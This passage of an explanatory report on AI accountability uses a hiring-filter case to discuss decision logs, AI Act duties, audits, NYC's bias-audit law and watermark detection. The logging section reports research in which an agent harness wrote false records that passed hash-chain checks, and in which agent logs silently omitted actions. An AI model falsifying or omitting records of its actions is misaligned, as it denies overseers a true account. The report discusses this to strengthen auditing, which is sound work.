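Seeding known errors would give a much clearer answer. Airport security software already does this by inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately telling the screener whether she caught them. For the filter, two experienced recruiters could read past applications without seeing the scores and choose 60 that both would have interviewed and 60 that both would have rejected. A colleague would disguise the details, give all 120 a failing score and mix them into the recruiter's queue over three months. The employer should tell the recruiter that test files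 exist, but not which ones, and remove them before any letters go out.

If she rescues six of the 60 good applications, her true detection rate for such errors is probably between 5 and 20 per cent. If she rescues 48, it is probably between 68 and 88 per cent. The other 60 files show whether she is reversing rejections indiscriminately. But she may be more alert because she knows about the test, and it covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to include. Some of the good applications should therefore contain career breaks, which the vendor knows the filter handles badly.

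A poor result alone does not show that the recruiter is at fault. The employer can repeat the test with five minutes per file, and then with a note about the filter's known weaknesses. It can also ask her, in confidence, which rejections she doubted but let stand. If she does much better with more time, whoever set the 40-second limit should answer for most of the errors she missed. If she doubted many rejections but was afraid to reverse them, her managers should answer for those. She can fairly answer for approving files she never opened, and for errors of a kind she reliably catches, if she had the time and authority to correct them.

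Spending five minutes on each file would take 700 hours a year. Together with the quarterly blind samples, that would use more than 1,200 of the 1,400 hours the filter saves. If the employer decides this is too much, the HR director should accept the recruiter's low detection rate in writing and answer for the errors that get through.

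## Keeping records that let a decision be reconstructed

To judge whether a recruiter or her manager should answer for a rejection, someone has to establish what happened to the application. Jankov and Piernot (2026) explain in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the company that must account for a decision often can't do this, because companies that connect their software to an AI service often log only its inputs and outputs. Their logs omit the model version, the prompt (the instructions given to the model), any documents the system retrieved, the thresholds, and any later processing of the result. The supplier may also have updated or replaced the model since the decision.

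In the hiring case, a log like that would contain the application, the applicant's score of 72 and the date, but not which version of the filter produced the score or what pass mark applied that day.

### A record of one decision

A sufficient record contains everything needed to run the decision again, plus what people did with the result. Suppose the employer raised its pass mark from 70 to 75 on 1 March and rejected the applicant two weeks later. The record might look like this:

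| Field | Entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number and time | A-20417, 14 March, 10:32 | Employer and vendor |
| Application | The CV she sent, and the text the filter extracted from it | Employer has the CV; vendor has the extracted text |
| Version | Filter version 8, built on the model company's January release | Vendor has the filter; model company has the underlying model |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | Scoring instructions, and the job description of 2 March | Vendor; employer also has the job description |
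| Settings | Scoring weights, and the seed for any random choices | Vendor |
| Score and later processing | Raw score of 0.72, converted to 72 | Vendor |
| Pass mark | 75, set by the head of recruitment on 1 March | Employer |
| Human review | Recruiter had the file open for 38 seconds, let the score stand and gave no reason | Employer |
| Outcome | Rejection letter sent on 16 March | Employer |

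The employer holds less than half of this, so both companies need to use the same case number, and the contract should require the vendor to hand over its part on request. Other uses need different fields. For an AI agent that decides whether a patient can join a clinical trial, for example, *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* recommends recording the version of the trial plan, the patient data the agent consulted, the criterion it applied and how confident it was.

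### Replaying the rejection

With every field available, an investigator can have the vendor load version 8 and score the same text with the same settings. The filter returns 72 again, which suggests that the record is complete enough to work from. (Some models give slightly different results each time, so the vendor may have to repeat the run and report the range.)

A score of 72 would have cleared the old pass mark, so the applicant would have gone through if the head of recruitment had not raised it. The vendor then removes the career break from a copy of her application, and version 8 gives the copy 78, which clears even the new mark. The record also shows that the recruiter had the file open for only 38 seconds. The head of recruitment therefore has to explain the mark, the vendor has to explain the penalty for career breaks, and whoever set the recruiter's workload has to explain the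 38 seconds. (Finding which part of the filter produced the penalty takes further tests.)

Suppose instead that nobody recorded the version, and the vendor was moving its customers from version 7 to version 8 that week. Both versions give the original application 72. Without the career break, version 7 gives it 73 and version 8 gives it 78. The conclusion about the recruiter's time still holds. So does the one about the pass mark, which depends only on the score and the two marks. But nobody can tell whether the applicant missed out on an interview because of her career break, and the vendor could truthfully reply that one of its two versions barely penalised breaks. Nor can anyone tell whether the vendor had tested the version that scored her, or which other applicants deserve a second look.

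If the two versions had given her different scores, her score would have shown which version produced it, but only if the vendor had kept both versions.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, prove a general version of this point. If checking a rule requires a field that no relevant entry contains, the log cannot show whether the system followed the rule, however many other events it contains. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adds that an auditor should report such a case as undecidable rather than as a violation, because something missing from the record may still have happened. The auditor should also name the record that would have settled the question and report its absence as a separate failing.

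### Design records

An investigator can identify version 8 from a decision log but needs design records to find out why the vendor built it that way. Data documentation would list which employers supplied the past hiring records, what years they cover and how many of the people in them had career breaks. Model documentation would give the filter's purpose, the pass marks the vendor tested and the results for each group. A change history would record why version 8 replaced version 7 and which tests the vendor repeated. Sign-offs would show who approved the release.

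Organisations tend to keep technical records and approvals in different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version was live, who approved it and whether anyone had made emergency fixes, but the records are spread across development tools, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes a single chronological trail in which approvals and waivers appear beside the technical events, each with an owner, a reason and any conditions. If the vendor's product manager had waived the career-break test to release version 8 on time, the waiver would appear just before the release.

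Published documentation is often incomplete and sometimes describes the wrong version. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) examined 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers, for evidence on 20 topics about how ethically they were built, such as consent, licensing, energy use and working conditions. A language model answered five yes-or-no questions about each topic in each document and had to quote evidence for every yes. Model cards, the short summaries published with models, scored an average of 1.77 out of 5. Following the cards' references to papers and other documents raised the average to 2.82. On topics such as fair wages and working conditions, between 58 and 85 per cent of the models still had no evidence.

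Following the references also reversed the apparent trend. Based on model cards alone, scores showed 14 large declines and 7 large improvements between releases. With the linked documents included, there were 7 large declines and 16 large improvements. Some linked documents described a different model or release, which is the same problem as the missing version in the hiring case. The scores measure disclosure, not conduct, and these are coding models, so the figures don't show how well hiring vendors document their products. But they suggest that a buyer should ask for the linked documents and check which version each describes.

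The vendor may not be able to fill every gap itself. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on what they disclose, and the average was about 41 out of 100. Training data was among the topics developers disclosed least about.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act covers design records better than decision logs. Article 11 of the amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the vendor to draw up technical documentation before releasing the filter and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system complies and contain at least the elements listed in an annex. The vendor must keep it available to the authorities for ten years after release. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments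 extend this option to somewhat larger firms (small mid-caps).

Article 12, which the amendments left unchanged, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the vendor and the employer. But the article lists specific fields, such as the time of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification.

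A vendor might therefore argue that its filter complies even if the logs don't record which version produced each score. A regulator could reply that nobody can identify a substantial modification from logs that don't distinguish between versions. Technical standards may settle this. According to Zhao, in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was at the final draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

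Articles 19 and 26 require the vendor and the employer to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If the applicant complains in the seventh month, the log of her rejection may already have been deleted, even though the vendor must keep its general documentation for years. An employer should keep the logs for at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim.

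Neither duty applies to logs held only by the model company, because that company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the filter. The vendor's contract with the model company has to cover those logs. An authority can demand the vendor's logs with a reasoned request, but these articles give the applicant no such power, so she may need a court order to see them.

### Records of what an agent did

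An AI agent can take actions as well as produce scores. If the employer lets one book interviews and send rejection letters, each entry in its log should identify the agent and its version, the person on whose behalf it acted, the permission it used, and the exact action, including the recipient and any attachment. Agents also pass work to other agents and tools, and Nian and colleagues point out that a log may identify the program that carried out the last step without showing who started the task.

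The permission matters because an agent's own software often records the approvals it received. Zhao constructs an example in which a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms the send in its chat window. The mail server records the delivery, but the separate server that issues permissions has a complete log with no permission for that recipient and document. Under the firm's own policy, that one email disproves its claim. The confirmation shows only that the chat software logged a click under somebody's account.

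Existing products and draft standards often fall short of this. Zhao notes that one draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the requested action, but not details such as the recipient. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information about 30 prominent agents. Twelve either gave users no way to monitor usage or only warned them when they reached a limit. Just seven published stable identifiers that let a website verify which agent was visiting. Some developers may keep better records than they describe publicly.

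### Making changes to a log detectable

A company that keeps its own log could edit it after a complaint. Tamper-evident logging makes such edits detectable by linking the entries together:

1. For the first entry, the software computes a hash, a short code derived from the entry's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code.
2. For the next entry, it computes a hash from that entry's contents and the previous hash together, and it continues in this way for every later entry.
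3. To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning. The first mismatch shows where someone altered, removed or reordered an entry.
4. From time to time, the company deposits the latest hash with an outside party.

In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, the calculation also includes each entry's position in the log:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash of entry n.

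If a manager changed the recruiter's 38 seconds to five minutes, the hash of that entry would no longer match. The manager could hide the edit by recomputing that hash and every later one, but the last hash would then differ from the copy held outside the company. Without an outside copy, everyone has to trust whoever runs the log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) stresses.

Even with an outside copy, the hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since that copy was made. It cannot show that they were true or that the log is complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by making the software that runs a coding agent write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

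Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran a widely used coding agent, SWE-agent, as released, and in 19 of 28 runs its records left out actions the model had requested. They noticed only because they kept a second log outside the agent's software. Comparing the two logs detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, with no false alarms among 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks in a controlled environment, and hiring software might produce more false alarms, but there too an omission can be detected only if somebody else has recorded the event.

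Dividing the work among companies scatters the evidence, but it also means that no single company writes all of it. In the hiring case, several sources could already provide a second record to check against the decision log. The vendor can count the applications it scored, and the employer's mail server can count the rejection letters it sent. If the log contains 8,400 rejections and the server sent 8,460 rejection letters, the employer has to explain the 60 extra letters.

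### The costs of keeping records

Keeping these records usually takes little computing time or storage. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an agent's action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record. Even at one megabyte per application, the employer's 12,000 applications a year would take up only 12 gigabytes. Keeping old versions of the filter working is harder, especially if they depend on a model that the model company runs on its own servers and later retires. The vendor may need a contract that lets it use that model for as long as applicants can complain.

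Privacy is a more serious problem. CVs contain sensitive details, and a career break may reveal an illness or a pregnancy. A shared log can contain hashes instead of the details, with the full record stored under stricter access. But anyone can work out a yes-or-no answer from a plain hash by hashing both possibilities, so the software should add secret random data before hashing. *aiAuthZ* can erase the encrypted details of old entries while leaving the chain verifiable. After that, the log still proves that a decision took place, but nobody can replay it. An employer has to choose between protecting old applicants' data and being able to investigate their complaints, which is a good reason to set a fixed retention period and suspend deletion for any disputed case.

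Trade secrets are easier to accommodate. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a vendor share signed references and hashes while keeping the underlying material to itself. The vendor could give the employer a hash of version 8 on the day of the decision. If a dispute arose, an auditor bound by confidentiality could check the version the vendor produced against that hash. This would reveal a substituted version, but it wouldn't stop the vendor from deleting version 8 or refusing access, so the contract has to prohibit both.

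People may also write records to protect themselves. A recruiter who must give a reason for every rejection will probably write something like "full application considered" and paste it 8,400 times. Automatic timestamps are harder to fake, but they also let managers monitor staff minute by minute. The employer could limit their use to reviewing disputed decisions and checking whether recruiters have enough time. The wish to protect oneself can also lead to useful records. A vendor that had tested for career breaks and warned the employer would want a record proving it. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an earlier computing system, PeerReview, whose signed logs could be used to clear machines falsely accused of breaking the rules.

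Companies with something to hide have an incentive not to keep records. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026) suggests that regulators could respond to missing evidence with a presumption against the operator or supplier. But it would be unfair to penalise the employer for a version number that only the vendor could have recorded. The presumption should apply to whichever company had the duty to keep the missing field. The companies can settle who has that duty in advance by adding the fields to their responsibility map.

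## Auditing a system from inside and outside

An audit is a systematic check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and the auditor can be an employee or an outsider. Employees can usually see the training data and talk to the people who made the decisions, but the company pays their salaries and can ignore their findings. Outsiders find it easier to publish an unwelcome result, but they may see only what the company chooses to show them. Some get no cooperation from the company and must find their own way to test the system.

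### Five stages of an internal audit

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, designed an audit for a dedicated team of employees to carry out before a product's release. The team checks the product against the company's own stated principles, and its findings can lead the company to abandon the product. The audit has five stages, and a vendor of a hiring filter could apply them as follows:

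1. Scoping. The auditors examine what the product is for and whom it could affect, then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They would ask here whether it is defensible to reject applicants for not resembling past hires.
2. Mapping. They record who built each part, interview the engineers and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method that lists how each part could fail and what would follow. The filter's handling of career breaks belongs on that list.
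3. Artifact collection. Using a checklist, they gather the documents that should already exist, such as a datasheet on the training data and a model card. If the vendor never wrote one, the auditors can make the product team write it.
4. Testing. They try inputs designed to make the system fail, and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles and agree a repair plan with the engineers. They also write a summary report and assemble a design history file, which lets a later reader reconstruct the main decisions.

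Raji and colleagues illustrate their audit method with two invented products. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the audit leads to more varied training data and a way for customers to opt in. The second predicts child abuse. The company might cancel it because a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. These examples do not test whether the method prevents harm.

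The method's weakness, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge, is that the auditors share an interest with the company they audit. Most of these researchers worked at Google, and two, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led its AI ethics team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its code of conduct. Gebru's dispute concerned research rather than a product audit, but an internal auditor with bad news about a product is in a similar position.

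In an internal audit, the product team answers only to its own managers. Raji and colleagues borrow many of their methods from aviation and medical devices, where outside regulators also check the work. They regard internal audits as one part of a system that includes outside checks, and suggest that outside auditors could use the documents internal audits produce.

### What outside auditors can find

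How much an outside auditor can find depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare access to a system's outputs, to the model's internal workings, and to information about how the developer built and deployed it. Applied to the hiring filter, the comparison looks like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
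|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit applications and compare the scores | Unequal pass rates; a lower score when a CV contains a career break | Failures on inputs nobody thought to try; the origin of a fault |
| Model internals | Search systematically for inputs that cause failures; study how the model represents a CV; retrain it | Odd wording that ruins a good score; a trace of the applicant's sex inside the model | Why the vendor built it this way; how employers use it |
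| Staff and documents | Read the training data, code and earlier tests; question the engineers | Hiring records in which managers avoided people with career breaks; a test the vendor skipped | Failures that nobody noticed or wrote down |

Outputs alone can mislead an auditor because nobody can try every possible application. A vendor that knows the tests can also adjust the filter to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Access to internals can sometimes support a stronger conclusion. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representation of a CV whether the applicant had taken a career break, the filter would be unlikely to penalise breaks. Casper and colleagues make this argument about whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views, but add that methods for interpreting models remain imperfect.

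Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more value on outputs. They argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because query access protects trade secrets and personal data and makes audits easier to standardise. In their view, further access should depend on what the auditor is trying to establish.

The two positions are compatible. An auditor can find out from outputs alone whether women pass the filter less often than men, but needs the training records to establish whether the vendor should have known why. If the vendor builds on another company's model, it may be unable to grant full access, because that company may run the model on its own servers. The vendor would then have to negotiate access for auditors in its contract with that company.

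Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through a restricted interface, or bringing them on site, as nuclear facilities do with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. A clean result from a few hundred test applications is much weaker evidence than one from an auditor who has read the training data.

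### Investigating without cooperation

Amnesty International published its *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* in December 2025 for journalists, campaigners and community groups who investigate governments. The work it describes can take years and may fail.

In the first stage, scoping, investigators decide whether to begin. They find out which agencies use algorithms, who may be suffering from them and what information is already public. They ask affected people what they want from an investigation, and check that no local group is already doing the work. They consider what could realistically change afterwards, and stop if the work would expose anyone to a danger they cannot reduce.

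The next stage is to gather information, and the toolkit recommends asking officials first, unless contacting them would be risky. Amnesty's researchers interviewed Danish officials about the government's welfare algorithms, but the officials refused a joint audit. Investigators can then use freedom-of-information laws to request documents, code and data, preferably in several short requests, because agencies can refuse a request that would take too long to answer. In some countries, people can also demand the data an organisation holds about them. Tender documents and job advertisements may show what an agency bought and who built it. The toolkit also advises checking redactions, since agencies sometimes apply them badly.

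Human rights research adds people's experiences of these systems. In Serbia, Amnesty studied a registry that combines government databases to help determine who qualifies for social assistance. A social worker explained that if someone in extreme poverty had several cars registered in their name, caseworkers used to understand that the cars had probably gone for scrap. The registry was not designed to allow for this. A technical test could miss the problem, because the system might be processing its data as intended.

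How investigators test a system depends on what they have obtained:

- With the code, the data and the trained model, they can run the system themselves.
- With only the code, they can rebuild the system and try it on public data and invented people. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, did this with the risk-scoring algorithm of France's family benefits agency.
- With neither, they can request data on outcomes. They need to know whom the system flagged in each group, whether it was right, and how the results compare with another method, such as random selection. Lighthouse used this approach in Sweden.

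The last two stages are advocacy and legal action, though investigators should plan both from the start. Campaigners who want to stop a system may need a short report timed for a vote. Changing public opinion takes longer and needs more evidence. Legal routes include data protection authorities, discrimination ombudsmen and courts. In France, Amnesty joined a coalition that asked the highest administrative court to order the withdrawal of the benefits algorithm.

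These methods work less well on private companies. A journalist could use freedom-of-information law to ask a city council about its hiring filter, but usually couldn't use it to ask a private employer. The journalist could still send that employer matched fictitious applications, or help rejected applicants request their own data where the law allows it.

### Whether the toolkits change anything

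Two earlier toolkits were written for different users. The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, wrote its *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* (2018) for lawyers and policy advocates. It explains the main concepts, describes systems that American governments use and suggests questions to ask about them. Academics worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and community groups to develop the *Algorithmic Equity Toolkit* (2020) for residents with no technical training. It includes questions to put to officials and a flowchart for recognising an automated system. A resident could use it at a council meeting, while Amnesty's toolkit would help a team with months to work and access to a statistician.

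The best evidence that such methods can change an outcome comes from Sweden. Lighthouse and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the social insurance agency's algorithm disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes for fraud investigations. The data protection authority then opened an investigation, which according to Amnesty led the agency to shut the system down. A lawsuit in New York achieved less. Amnesty and a privacy group sued the police for records of facial recognition at protests, a court ordered disclosure in 2022, and the police have handed over nearly 2,700 documents.

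Amnesty's toolkit draws on these cases, so they support its methods but cannot show that publishing the toolkit made a difference. Evidence that either of the two older toolkits changed even one decision is hard to find. Accounts of the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit mostly describe how its creators designed it with community groups. People may still have benefited, since a resident who asks a better question at a meeting rarely leaves a record of its effect.

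### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The Dutch city of Rotterdam allowed an unusually complete outside test of one of its machine-learning models. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients on how likely they were to be breaking the rules. Officials used the scores to help decide whom to investigate, and people under investigation could lose their benefits.

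Lighthouse sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests early in a series on such systems. It eventually obtained Rotterdam's source code, list of variables with their relative importance, evaluations, trained model and raw data. It published the results with *WIRED* magazine in March 2023.

The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age and number of children, but also the length of their last relationship, whether they played sports and a caseworker's opinion of their ability to persuade others. It was trained on data from about 12,700 people whom the city had already investigated, so it could have reproduced any bias in how officials chose them.

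The journalists had the trained model, so they could change one fact about a typical recipient and recompute the risk score. The score rose if the recipient was a woman, had children or spoke poor Dutch. Language was a particular concern because it can be a proxy for foreign origin even if a model's inputs don't include ethnicity.

The city had already suspended the model in 2021, after its Court of Audit, an independent municipal body, warned that year that the system could produce biased results. The official auditors influenced the decision to stop, and the journalists later showed in detail what the model had been doing. Rotterdam drew worldwide criticism partly because it had disclosed so much. An agency that refuses every request can avoid such scrutiny, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

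### Public algorithm registers

People cannot request the records of a system they have never heard of. A public algorithm register lists the systems a government uses, usually with their purpose and a contact. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first registers in 2020.

In 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Open Government Partnership published *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector*, which reviewed more than 40 policies around the world, including registers, impact assessments and audits. Most of the policies were too new for anyone to know whether they worked.

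Since then, researchers and official auditors have learned more about whether organisations comply with these policies than about whether the policies reduce harm. The UK government made its register compulsory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Researchers likewise found far more tools in Canadian departments than published assessments. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, a practice discussed in a state audit covered by City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools, and nobody can tell which without an independent count.

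An incomplete register still helps people affected by the systems it lists. But officials who want to avoid scrutiny can leave out the systems that most need it, so a regulator should compare the register with procurement records.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of compulsory audits. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, and it covers automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

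The law sets no limit on the disparity an audit may find. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although federal discrimination law would still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants.

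The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools count, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

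This definition could exempt the employer in the hiring case. The employer might argue that its recruiter weighs the whole application and that the score is only one factor. The recruiter's 40-second reviews catch few errors, but they could help the employer avoid an audit. An inspector would have to examine the override rate and the test results to see how much the score affects decisions.

Employers also have reasons to hide an audit. A poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a lawyer may advise that breaking the city's law is cheaper than publishing the evidence. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had withheld audits for this reason. They also said that many tools had ratios below four-fifths, yet only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. This difference is consistent with selective publication but does not prove it. One employer took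 down an audit showing two low ratios and did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it.

### What the published audits contain

The tools look worse in a larger collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below four-fifths. This is consistent with the earlier count, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53 per cent.

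Many audits could not show how a tool affected a particular employer's applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. In the hiring case, such an audit would probably miss the effect of raising the pass mark from 70 to 75. Auditors may also use test data if there is too little real data. Two audits that did this revealed little about real applicants, because one used randomly generated scores and the other used data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

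Missing information is an even more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group. If x people are missing, the group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

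Suppose 270 of 1,000 women and 330 of 1,000 men pass the filter, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.82. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women, the ratio would be 0.68 if none of them passed and 1.19 if all of them did. Publishing the ratio to two decimal places therefore greatly overstates its precision.

Under this extreme assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues admit is unlikely to hold, 70 per cent of the published ratios they could check might really be below four-fifths. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure was 28 per cent. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data was missing.

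### A regulator that found one problem

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

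The department relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

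These numbers help explain why employers felt little pressure to comply. Rejected applicants are unlikely to know that a tool scored them, so few could complain. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026) described more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. It was describing the department's work in general, so it is too early to say that enforcement of the hiring law has improved.

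### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the audit's outcome. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors, three of whom produced more than half of the reports.

AI auditors have few rules comparable to those for financial auditors, whom companies also pay to check their books. Financial auditors work under common standards, and in the United States a public board oversees them and the law restricts their conflicts of interest.

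An experiment with pollution audits suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more truthful. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the usual arrangement often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. The new arrangement led to more truthful reports, and the factories then polluted less.

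Fairness is harder to measure than chimney emissions, so the repeat checks might work less well for hiring tools. The experiment also changed several things at once, so its results can't be attributed to the source of payment alone. But a city could copy the arrangement cheaply by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

Independent auditors would still achieve little if nobody acted on their findings. Local Law 144 depends partly on applicants avoiding employers with bad audit results, but trained students often could not find the results within half an hour. An applicant who needs the job may apply anyway. The other source of pressure on employers is discrimination law, but federal agencies have become less willing to enforce it on the basis of unequal outcomes.

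Protecting employers from lawsuits based on their own audits would remove one reason to hide the audits, but it could also deprive rejected applicants of their best evidence. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a better approach, in which employers must send every audit to the regulator and the regulator publishes them all in one place. The city could also require a short explanation from any employer that uses a scoring tool but considers itself exempt. The employer in the hiring case would then have to file a statement, signed by a named manager, that its recruiter's judgement outweighs the filter's score, and an inspector could ask to see the recruiter's 40-second reviews.

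## Tracing an output through a deployed system

An audit can show that a hiring filter disadvantages women without explaining why it rejected one particular applicant. To explain a single harmful output, an investigator has to work backwards from it. The investigator needs to know which system produced the output, which parts of the input influenced it and, where several AI agents took part, which of them made the mistake. The responsibility map then shows who answers for that part of the system. (Tracing a fault to the training behind it takes other methods.)

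Most techniques for tracing an output provide only a lead. To confirm it, the investigator usually has to run the system again with one thing changed.

### Which system produced it

A filter's score is usually easy to trace because it has a case number, but free text is harder. Suppose the employer uses an AI agent to write rejection letters, although recruiters sometimes write their own. One applicant receives a letter explaining that the company prefers people without family commitments. The employer blames the agent, and the agent's vendor blames a recruiter.

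Provider logs are the most direct evidence. If the vendor kept the agent's outputs, an investigator can search them for the letter. A match shows that the agent returned that text, and the log may also show whose account requested it. Finding no match is less conclusive, because the vendor may have deleted the entry or the recruiter may have used a different company's chatbot.

Signed metadata travels with the file instead. Under C2PA, an industry standard used mostly for images and video, the software that creates a file can attach a statement of how it made the file. It adds a hash of the contents and signs both with a private key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made the statement and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the statement is true. A screenshot or a copied paragraph leaves the metadata behind, so a file without it could have come from anywhere.

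### How a watermark test reaches a verdict

A statistical watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting. The design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time:

1. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the model's vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
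2. It slightly raises the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often when several words would do.
3. A detector that has the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens in a suspect text.
4. The detector calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary.

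Say the letter has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green each time. An unwatermarked text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. This letter has 130, so z is 4.2. With a threshold of 4, the detector reports a watermark, and an unwatermarked text would exceed that threshold about three times in 100,000. If recruiters wrote all 8,400 of the employer's yearly rejection letters themselves, the detector would wrongly flag about one letter every four years with a threshold of 4, and about 190 a year with a threshold of 2.

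Those rates assume that green tokens turn up independently, like heads in coin tosses. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) proves that the test controls false positives provided that no single repeated context makes up too much of the text. Rejection letters are full of stock phrases, so if a recruiter's own template happens to contain many green tokens, the detector could flag every letter based on it.

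Measured error rates can also be much higher than three in 100,000. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) tested a related method and found false positives in 1.2 per cent of unwatermarked samples for one model and 15.4 per cent for another. The paper calls both rates "extremely low", but at the higher rate the detector would wrongly flag about 77 of 500 unwatermarked texts. Before relying on a match, an investigator should find out how often the detector flags ordinary rejection letters.

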